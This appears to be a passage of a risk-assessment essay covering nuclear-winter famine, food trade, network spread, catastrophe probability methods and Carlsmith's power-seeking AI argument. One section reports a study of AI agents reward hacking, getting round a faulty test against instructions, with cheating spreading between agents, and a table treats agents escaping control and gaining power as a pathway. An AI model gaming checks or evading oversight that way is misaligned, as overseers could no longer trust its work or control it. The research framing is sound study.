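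### Famine in countries outside a nuclear war

Nuclear weapons could make e large by setting cities on fire. If enough soot from the fires rose above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out, it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years.

Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes a 2022 study of the resulting hunger, led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Xia's team fed the results of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries to calculate how much food each country would have in the second year after a war if international food trade stopped. In the version below, people eat half the grain that now goes to livestock. Each country gives as many people as possible enough to live on, and the rest get nothing.

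| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Weapons used | Deaths from the explosions | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

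The first three rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. In the last row, bombs fall on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. About 2.1 billion people lived in those seven countries in 2010, the year of the study's population data, so at least 3 billion of the people without food would live in countries that no bomb hit.

Countries outside a war could lose more food to the cold than those fighting it. In the 37-million-tonne scenario, the food supply falls by 5 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Pakistan, but by 75 per cent in China and 88 per cent in Russia, because cooling damages farming most at high latitudes. These figures exclude the bombs' destruction in India and Pakistan.

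Other crop models also predict large losses. *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* used six of them to estimate harvests after a war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot. In the simulations, world production over five years fell by an average of 13 per cent for maize and 17 per cent for soybeans. The total loss in a single year was about 12 per cent, four times the largest on record.

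The main scientific dispute is whether burning cities would send a great deal of soot to high altitude. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that researchers largely agree that this much soot at that height would cool the planet. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally do not. Ross thinks the laboratories' interests influence their judgement, which is a reason to check their work carefully but does not show that they are wrong.

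The death toll depends heavily on how much of the soot rises high enough. If only a seventh did in the 37-million-tonne scenario, the outcome would be close to that of the 5-million-tonne scenario, and the number of people without food would fall from 2.1 billion to about 255 million.

The US Congress asked for an independent review of this research. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), concludes that uncertainty builds up at every step from the first explosion to the effects on society, and is greatest for the fires and for how people would respond. The review committee thinks a country at war would probably use about half its arsenal, whereas some earlier studies assumed it would use everything. The committee's scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, less than half as many as in Xia's largest. A United Nations panel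 is expected to publish another assessment in 2027.

People's response could change the outcome as much as the physics. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues calculated what share of the world's minimum food needs people could still meet in the worst scenario, with 150 million tonnes of soot.

| Measures, each row adding to the one above | Without food trade | With food trade |
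|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and less food for animals and biofuels | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stored food, and priority for people over animals | 51% | 69% |
| New food sources, such as seaweed, greenhouses and sugar made from wood | 68% | 109% |

With neither trade nor any of these measures, the figure is 15 per cent. Rivers and colleagues describe their results as a best case, which leaves out further fighting, economic collapse and the loss of trade in fertiliser and seeds. Any of these would make the measures harder to carry out. Preparation could therefore prevent much of the famine, but a country could not prevent it by choosing not to own nuclear weapons.

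### How food trade carries a loss to importers

A country can also suffer because its suppliers depend on a technology. In the model that Rivers and colleagues use, the world's farms produced about 116 per cent of minimum food needs in 2020. If food trade had stopped while harvests stayed normal, countries could have met only 94 per cent of those needs, even if they had rationed food and given people priority. The shortfall equals the needs of more than 400 million people.

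Trade usually protects importers because bad harvests rarely strike everywhere at once, so importers can normally find another seller. In *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026) examined records from 1961 to 2023. Production fell by about 30 per cent in a typical country's worst year, but world production rarely fell by more than 5 per cent.

That protection weakens when exporters keep food for themselves. *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024) points out that the steps one country takes to limit its own losses can shift those losses to others.

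Low adoption can give a country only partial protection against the loss of electricity and industry that Moersdorf and colleagues modelled. Farms that use little fertiliser and machinery would lose the least, but Jehn and colleagues note in their study of food trade after catastrophes that such farms are rarely in the main exporting countries. For example, a country that grows 60 units of food with simple methods and imports 40 would have 74 units left if its harvest fell by 10 per cent and its imports by half. A country that grew all 100 units with industrial methods and lost 48 per cent would have 52. The first country would be better off, but it would still lose about a quarter of its food, mostly because the countries it imports from rely on industrial farming.

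A few exporters matter far more than the rest. When Jehn and colleagues removed countries from their trade model at random, the network weakened slowly, but when they removed the most active exporters first, it collapsed after losing 10 to 20 per cent of them.

### Spread thresholds and hubs

Highly connected countries, firms or computers, known as hubs, also affect whether a worm or disease can spread at all. If everyone mixes evenly and each case would infect R others in a fully susceptible population, an outbreak shrinks once the susceptible share falls below 1/R. This threshold is a quarter for the worm that contacts four households from each infected one.

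Adoption is rarely even across regions. Suppose an infected household would infect four others if every household had a vulnerable device. If 20 per cent of households in every region have one, each infected household infects only 0.8 others, and the outbreak dies out. But if the same number of devices are concentrated in one-fifth of the regions, so that every household there has one, and people mostly have contact within their own region, each infected household infects about four others. Households elsewhere are safe, but the outbreak happens only because the devices are concentrated.

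Links can be uneven too. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani analysed infections that spread through networks in which some members, or nodes, have many more links than others. Their spreading rate is the rate at which an infected node infects each neighbour, divided by the rate at which it recovers. The infection persists if this is above:

mean number of links / mean squared number of links

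Squaring gives hubs extra weight, because a hub is both more likely to catch an infection and able to pass it to more neighbours.

In a network of 1,000 nodes with ten links each, the threshold is 10/100, or 0.1. If 900 nodes instead have five links and 100 have 55, the mean is still ten, but the mean square rises to 325 and the threshold falls to about 0.03. A worm with a spreading rate of 0.05 would die out in the first network and persist in the second.

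The same formula shows why an average adoption rate can mislead. If only adopters can catch the worm, only their links count towards the mean square, while the mean in the numerator stays at ten.

| Who can catch the worm in the network with hubs | Threshold |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 nodes | 0.031 |
| Only the 100 hubs | 0.033 |
| A random 100 nodes | 0.31 |
| Everyone except the 100 hubs | 0.44 |

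If the tenth of nodes that adopt are the hubs, the network can thus be almost as open to an outbreak as if every node had adopted. Large firms tend to have more customers and suppliers than small ones and adopt AI more often, so the hubs are probably among the first users. However, protecting only the hubs makes an outbreak much harder to sustain, as the last row shows. The formula assumes that nodes are linked at random, given the number of links each has, which is not true of real networks of firms and computers.

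### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents can pass on behaviour as well as software faults. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it got round the faulty test anyway.

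Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading commercial models, and recorded each experiment's design and predictions before running it. Most agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7 per cent of the agents using that model cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of one another's code, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

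Catching cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

To study how cheating spreads on a larger scale, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any label. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents warned others about the faulty test, that share reached only 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

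Seeing honest teammates fail also led some agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. The cheating did not last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

Every agent in these networks had the same number of neighbours, so the results cannot show the effect of hubs. The networks also contained only one model, although models differed greatly in other experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A network that mixed resistant and susceptible models might stay below the threshold for spread, which would be a benefit of uneven adoption. Nobody has tested this with Vaid's design. All the tasks were programming problems, so the rates may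 differ for agents that move money or run machinery.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that learned ways to cheat from a message board used by other agents. The foundation warns that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged them less than it seems.

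### Islands and manual skills

Remote places offer a better chance of survival when they can feed themselves. In *Island Refuges for Surviving Nuclear Winter and Other Abrupt Sunlight-Reducing Catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) looked for island countries that could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter, then compared them on other measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu seemed the most resilient.

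An island refuge needs more than food. Boyd and Wilson's closer study of New Zealand found weaknesses in its energy supply and in its ability to make essential parts if trade stopped. The country closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel, so it could produce plenty of milk but lack diesel for the tankers that collect it from farms. Refuges might also have to share their supplies, as Xia's team expect that Australia and New Zealand would receive many refugees from hungrier countries.

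An island has a clearer advantage in a pandemic because it can close its borders before the disease arrives. New Zealand kept COVID-19 largely out until most of its people had been vaccinated. But it continued to trade throughout, and a much deadlier disease might leave too few healthy sailors and factory workers abroad to supply it.

Within a country, a service that people can still run by hand is the equivalent of an island. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by remotely opening switches at electrical substations. Staff restored the supply within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches themselves. This worked because the equipment still allowed manual control and the companies still employed people who knew how to use it.

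Such skills can fade within months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The study was not a randomized trial, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that keeps all its doctors could still lose some of its ability to work without AI.

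Manual services also depend on outside suppliers. A clinic that keeps paper records can carry on without computers for a while, but the wholesaler that sends its medicines may not be able to.

### Power in the hands of the leaders

People without a technology can also be vulnerable to those who have it. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, Britain attacked China with steamships that could travel upriver against the wind and current, while China had no steam warships of its own.

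An economic lead can turn into a military one. If one of two countries with equal output adopts a technology that raises its growth to 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 2 per cent, its output will be about 4.5 times the other's after 20 years. If both spend the same share of output on their armed forces, the first will spend about 4.5 times as much. The same arithmetic applies to firms that compete for skilled staff, computing power or political influence.

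Those who have not adopted a technology may still bear its risks without having any control over them. In 2017, countries without nuclear weapons secured a UN treaty banning such weapons, and Ross reports that the danger of worldwide climate damage was an important reason. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so the countries that could face famine after a nuclear war still have no say in whether one begins.

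Closing the gap in adoption would not always make people safer. Sharing a dangerous capability more widely would reduce the leading adopters' power over everyone else, but it would also give more groups the means to do harm.

### When unevenness protects

Non-users form a real reserve only if three conditions hold:

- Independent supply: they can get food, fuel, medicines and spare parts without the technology, and so can their suppliers.
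- Retained skills: enough people know how to do the work by other means, practise it and have the equipment for it.
- No physical or biological route of harm: soot, gases or a pathogen cannot reach them.

No country can cut itself off from the winds and ocean currents that carry some threats. People can cut digital links and sometimes transport links, so a community with its own supplies and skills has its best chance against a software failure. It has much less chance against a deliberate attack that uses the technology.

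A reserve of non-users protects only the people in it. If 60 per cent of humanity depended on a system and a sixth of them died when it failed, a tenth of humanity would die even if every non-user survived. Uneven adoption can therefore make human extinction much less likely while leaving the risk of a global catastrophe almost unchanged.

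## How to combine the conditions into an assessment

To judge a technology, an assessor usually has to combine several uncertain conditions. This is simpler when a pathway depends on a physical condition that scientists can check by calculation.

### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere

By 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if the energy released made more nitrogen fuse, the reaction could spread around the planet. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Oppenheimer's colleague Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Edward Teller's first calculation of the danger. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller analysis in a 1946 Los Alamos report, which stayed classified until 1973.

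For the reaction to spread, fusion must release energy faster than the hot air loses it. The air loses most of this energy as radiation. Fast-moving nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating more nitrogen.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided with enough energy. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was in the thousands at lower temperatures and fell to a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees.

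An atomic bomb reaches only millions of degrees. To start the reaction, it would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because energetic particles would escape a smaller ball before they could keep it hot. The bomb tested in 1945 fell short of this by a factor of roughly 100 million. The pathway therefore fails two necessary conditions, because no such bomb could heat enough air and the reaction would die out even if one did.

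The three physicists still recommended further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that the oceans would need 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to sustain a spreading reaction. Starting it would also take a bomb of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. This result is more useful than a plain "no" because it shows how large a mistake would have to be to change the answer.

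A 1959 magazine article claimed that the scientists had put the chance of ignition at slightly under three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's later reply that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Bethe was right about the physics, but anyone deciding in 1945 whether to run the test also had to consider whether the calculation had missed something.

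### Allowing for flawed arguments

A safety calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. If X is the disaster and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, or 10^-9. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 10^-3 × 10^-3, or 10^-6, to the risk. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure. Even if the calculation showed that a disaster was impossible, the risk from a possible flaw would remain.

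A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

An assessment can have errors in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats rock. The mistake about lithium at Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. NASA's loss of a Mars spacecraft in 1999 was a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

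Longer arguments have more places for a mistake. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent. The analysis put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year, which is far too small to trust given that chance of error. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom found and fixed a gap in the argument.

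A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. Physicists had two main reasons to think that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator, would be harmless. The black holes should evaporate at once, and if they didn't, any that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A second argument reduces the doubt less if it relies on the same assumption as the first.

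The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 only as an illustration, and most flaws would not mean that disaster follows. An arithmetic error in the 1946 analysis would have mattered only if it hid a ratio below one, and at the temperatures a bomb can reach, it would have had to be enormous to do that. A large safety margin therefore protects against errors in the analysis as well as against the hazard.

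The correction matters most for tiny risks. If an assessor puts a risk at 10 per cent and the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, allowing for that possibility changes the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Most disputed pathways involve human decisions and have risks far above one in a billion, so the estimates for their individual conditions matter more than the correction.

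### How to calculate the risk of a pathway

A pathway leads to catastrophe only if all its necessary conditions hold. The probability that five conditions all hold is:

P(C1) × P(C2 given C1) × P(C3 given C1 and C2) × … × P(C5 given C1 to C4)

For a laboratory pathogen to cause a global catastrophe, five things might have to go wrong: the laboratory makes a dangerous strain, the strain escapes, local officials miss the first cases, other countries fail to contain the outbreak, and no treatment arrives in time. If each has a probability of 0.5 and they are independent, the probability that all five happen is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent.

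But these failures tend to occur together. A government that inspects its laboratories badly may also be slow to notice an outbreak. If the first condition has a probability of 0.5 and each of the four later ones has a probability of 0.8 given those before it, the probability of all five is 0.5 × 0.8^4, or about 20 per cent. Each condition could still have a probability of 0.5 when considered alone, and an assessor who multiplied those figures would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than six.

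Combining several pathways requires a different calculation, because any one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose three pathways have probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 per cent over the same period. The chance that at least one occurs is between 3 and 6 per cent. It is 3 per cent if the two less likely pathways occur only when the most likely one does, 5.9 per cent if all three are independent, and 6 per cent if no two can occur together.

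These limits cover only the listed pathways. A pathway that nobody has thought of can raise the total above 6 per cent, so a low figure for one pathway does not prove that a technology is safe.

### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

The best-known use of this method for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which is about AI systems that seek power over people because it helps them achieve other goals. Carlsmith divides the pathway into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

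| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use these systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
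| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

This form lets an assessor update the estimate. If the first premise became certain and the other figures stayed the same, Carlsmith's original estimate would rise from 5 to 8 per cent. It also shows where people disagree. Someone who put the third row at 80 per cent and accepted the other figures would double the result.

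Critics object that such arguments produce low probabilities almost automatically. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People divide an event into many stages and give each a moderate probability, because a figure near 100 per cent feels overconfident. They may also forget to raise the probabilities of later stages after assuming that the earlier ones have happened, or overlook routes that skip a stage.

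Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gives a much higher estimate of 77 per cent, based on three conditions. He suspects that even this is too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because a catastrophe might not meet all three. But he attributes the gap between 77 and 5 per cent mainly to disagreement about AI itself. For example, he expects very capable AI to arrive sooner, and would give humanity much better odds if it arrived after 2070.

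Carlsmith anticipated the problem. Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, and an appendix discusses how multi-step arguments can mislead. Dividing an event into stages also does not always produce a low probability. For example, five stages at 90 per cent each give 59 per cent. The fallacy is therefore a reason to check Carlsmith's figures, but it does not show that they are too low.

One way to check the figures is to estimate the probability of several premises together. Carlsmith's first three figures multiply to 21 per cent, and the last three to 25 per cent. If someone accepts all six figures but puts the probability that the first three premises are all true at 40 per cent, at least one of that person's estimates must be wrong.

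The omission of some routes to catastrophe is a stronger objection if anyone treats 5 per cent as the total risk from AI. Carlsmith presents the argument as covering one specific worry, and it leaves out a ruler who orders an AI to seize power, a terrorist who uses one to design a pathogen, and a gradual loss of human influence without any power-seeking AI. The figure is also an estimate of permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so an assessor cannot simply add it to estimates of mass deaths.

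### Why conditions belong to pathways

A condition essential to Carlsmith's argument, such as an AI's ability to plan, may be irrelevant when a person does the planning. Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) therefore describe the properties of a dangerous autonomous AI as "neither a universal checklist nor sufficient conditions for catastrophe". They give each pathway its own set of factors.

| Pathway | Factors |
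|---|---|
| An AI acts on aims that people did not intend | Capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic skill, degree of misalignment, weak safeguards |
| A person misuses an AI | Capability, access, severity of the misuse, weak safeguards |
| An organisation handles AI badly | Capability, access, organisational weakness, weak safeguards |
| Competition leads to unsafe use | Capability, access, competitive pressure, weak safeguards |

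Multiplying scores is appropriate only for conditions that a particular pathway requires, because multiplication makes every factor necessary. If an assessor scored every factor from 0 to 1 and multiplied the scores, an AI with no autonomy would score zero for total risk, even if it could tell an attacker how to make a weapon. The same problem arises if someone applies RAND's four requirements for extinction to every AI catastrophe.

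Capability, access and weak safeguards appear in all four rows, so they are good candidates for conditions that AI pathways share, but they are not proven necessary. Sienicki and Sienicki intend the lists as factors to investigate, and say that a factor missing from a list may still be relevant. Access in particular may not be necessary, because an AI can also act through people.

They also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it becomes permanent. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, Q the probability that people avoid every permanent outcome if it happens, and g the probability of a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe. The permanent outcomes are extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The total probability of any of them is:

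p(1 − Q) + g

If p is 2 per cent, Q is 90 per cent and g is 0.5 per cent, the total is 0.7 per cent. An assessor who considered only sudden disasters would miss g, which includes gradual disempowerment and makes up most of the total.

Q can also fall when the world becomes safer. In this example, recoverable catastrophes have a probability of 1.8 per cent and permanent ones 0.2 per cent. Suppose better prevention cuts these to 0.9 and 0.18 per cent. Both risks are lower, but Q falls from 90 to 83 per cent because permanent catastrophes make up a larger share of the remaining risk. An assessor should therefore compare the probability of each kind of catastrophe before and after a policy, not just the chance of recovery.

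The framework helps an assessor avoid accounting mistakes, but it provides no estimates, so the evidence for each number has to come from elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki also do not specify how the factors in each pathway combine.

### Official lists of criteria

Governments and international bodies have their own criteria for severe risks. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. The risk must be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on these models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

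The Act does not treat wide use as necessary, because either source of impact is enough. It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and that its reach is high if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The training threshold can identify a model before anyone uses it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, divides the characteristics of systemic risk into essential and contributing ones. The essential ones follow the Act's definition. The contributing ones include reach, speed, cascading effects and irreversibility, so a risk can qualify as systemic without them.

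The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council started instead from known hazards. In their study, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), experts judged which of 302 hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. The study used 254 survey responses to select ten hazards, including pandemics, nuclear weapons, infrastructure disruption and international war, and then described ten characteristics they share. Respondents pointed out that the original list of 302 left out climate change and AI.

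| Characteristic | EU code of practice | Stauffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The risk grows with the model's reach | The hazard affects several continents |
| Speed | Harm can appear faster than people can limit it | Harm grows exponentially and spreads itself |
| Cascades | One harm can trigger or worsen others | Impacts spread rapidly between sectors and regions |
| Irreversibility | People may be unable to undo the harm | Social and economic systems change permanently |
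| Few people needed | A small number of actors or events can cause great harm | Not listed |
| Loss of cooperation | Not listed | The hazard erodes trust between countries |

The two lists agree on four characteristics, which is some evidence that these are useful warning signs but doesn't show that they are necessary. For instance, a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity even if the survivors later rebuilt everything. Some of the characteristics also describe the result rather than its cause. Saying that a hazard has severe effects across the world is close to saying that it is a global catastrophe, which doesn't help predict one.

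Stauffer and colleagues selected hazards by how strongly respondents agreed about them. All 26 people who judged international war thought it could escalate, while those who judged flash floods split 38 to 39. This measures consensus about whether a hazard could escalate, not how likely it is to do so or how many people it could kill. The ten selected hazards include harmful algal blooms, which can poison seafood and damage fisheries but have no obvious way to kill a tenth of humanity. They also did not test whether the other 292 hazards lacked the ten characteristics. A computer worm that spreads quickly around the world has several of these characteristics but may do only recoverable damage.

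These lists are most useful for deciding which technologies to examine. To judge a particular technology, an assessor also needs to know whether there is a complete pathway from it to a global catastrophe.

### A procedure for assessing a technology

An assessor can do this in six steps.

1. Name the outcome. The death of a tenth of humanity, human extinction and permanent loss of control need separate assessments.
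2. List the pathways. Start with accidents, deliberate attacks, conflict between states, failures of things people depend on, and slow changes. For each pathway, the three defence layers (prevention, response and resilience) help to reveal missing steps.
3. Mark each condition as necessary or aggravating. Imagine removing the condition while everything else stays the same. If the pathway can still reach the outcome, perhaps through a substitute, the condition is only aggravating, meaning that it makes the outcome more likely or more severe.
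4. Choose an indicator for each necessary condition, and make sure that it measures that condition. Market concentration, for example, does not show how long a hospital can manage without its supplier.
5. Find the weakest link, which is the necessary condition that is furthest from being met or easiest to prevent.
6. State what evidence would change the verdict, before that evidence arrives.

Average scores are unsuitable for the fifth step. If four of five necessary conditions score 10 out of 10 and the other scores zero, the average is 8, even though the pathway is impossible. A score of zero on an aggravating condition should not rule out a pathway.

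The condition least likely to be met is often the best one to act on, though the cost of acting matters too. Halving the probability of any necessary condition halves the risk of the pathway, provided that the other conditional probabilities stay the same. Lowering a probability from 10 to 5 per cent therefore reduces the risk as much as lowering one from 90 to 45 per cent, and it may be easier.

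The table applies the procedure to one pathway for each of four technologies.

| Step | Nuclear weapons | Self-spreading pathogen | Cloud computing | Present-day AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Death of a tenth of humanity | Death of a tenth of humanity | Death of a tenth of humanity | Permanent loss of human control |
| Pathway | A large war causes worldwide famine | An engineered pathogen causes a pandemic | A long outage stops essential services | AI agents escape control and gain power |
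| Necessary conditions | Leaders use many weapons; enough soot rises high; food supplies cannot make up the loss | Someone makes a pathogen that is both contagious and deadly enough; it gets out; people fail to contain it | Survival depends on the services; most of the world loses them; repairs take longer than stocks and fallbacks last | Agents act against people's wishes; they get past safeguards; they gain enough power to resist; people cannot regain control |
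| Aggravating conditions | More weapons on high alert; bans on food exports | More laboratories doing dangerous work; AI that helps attackers; a long incubation period | Few suppliers; tight coupling | Wide use; competition between developers; cheating that spreads between agents |
| Indicators | Warheads ready for use; soot from large fires; food reserves | Trials with trained people; screening of DNA orders; time needed to produce a vaccine | Days that food, water and power can continue without the cloud | Time agents can operate undetected; number of people needed to keep AI running |
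| Weakest link | Food supplies that cannot make up the loss | Making a suitable pathogen | An outage that lasts long enough | Power that people cannot take back |
| Verdict in late 2026 | The weapons exist; the soot and the food response are uncertain | Possible in principle; nobody has shown that a small team could do it | No known cloud outage has come close | Agents have got past safeguards, but AI still depends on people |
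| What would change it | Better evidence on soot; tested plans for feeding people without sunlight | A small team completes the key steps with harmless material | A planned shutdown shows that food or power cannot restart | Agents survive for months despite efforts to stop them, or AI needs far fewer people |

The choice of outcome affects which conditions are necessary. In the largest war that Xia's team modelled, the explosions killed 360 million people, which is less than half of a tenth of humanity. Killing a tenth of humanity in that scenario would therefore also require a famine or some other later harm. If the outcome were the death of 100 million people, the explosions would be enough and the dispute about soot would matter much less.

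An assessment also has to put a number on "deadly enough". The share of humanity that a pathogen kills is the share that catches it multiplied by the share of those infected who die. If half of humanity caught the disease, it would have to kill a fifth of those infected to reach the benchmark. If containment limited it to a tenth of humanity, it would have to kill everyone it infected to reach the benchmark, though a less deadly disease might still kill tens of millions of people.

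For cloud computing, the verdict depends mainly on how long an outage could last. A longer record of brief outages would not settle this, because attackers or physical damage could prevent repairs in a way that ordinary faults do not. A planned shutdown of one region's food distribution would provide more relevant evidence.

A full assessment has to cover AI in more than one column. AI belongs in the pathogen column because it might help attackers, and it could increase nuclear risk by giving leaders a false warning. The column for AI agents also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which has its own necessary conditions. A single score for AI would average pathways with different conditions, outcomes and remedies.

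How often to repeat an assessment depends on how fast the conditions change. Nuclear arsenals change slowly enough for a yearly review, though a crisis between nuclear-armed states would require an immediate one. Leading AI models change within months, so an assessment of AI should name the models it covers and expire when developers start using much more capable ones, even if only internally.
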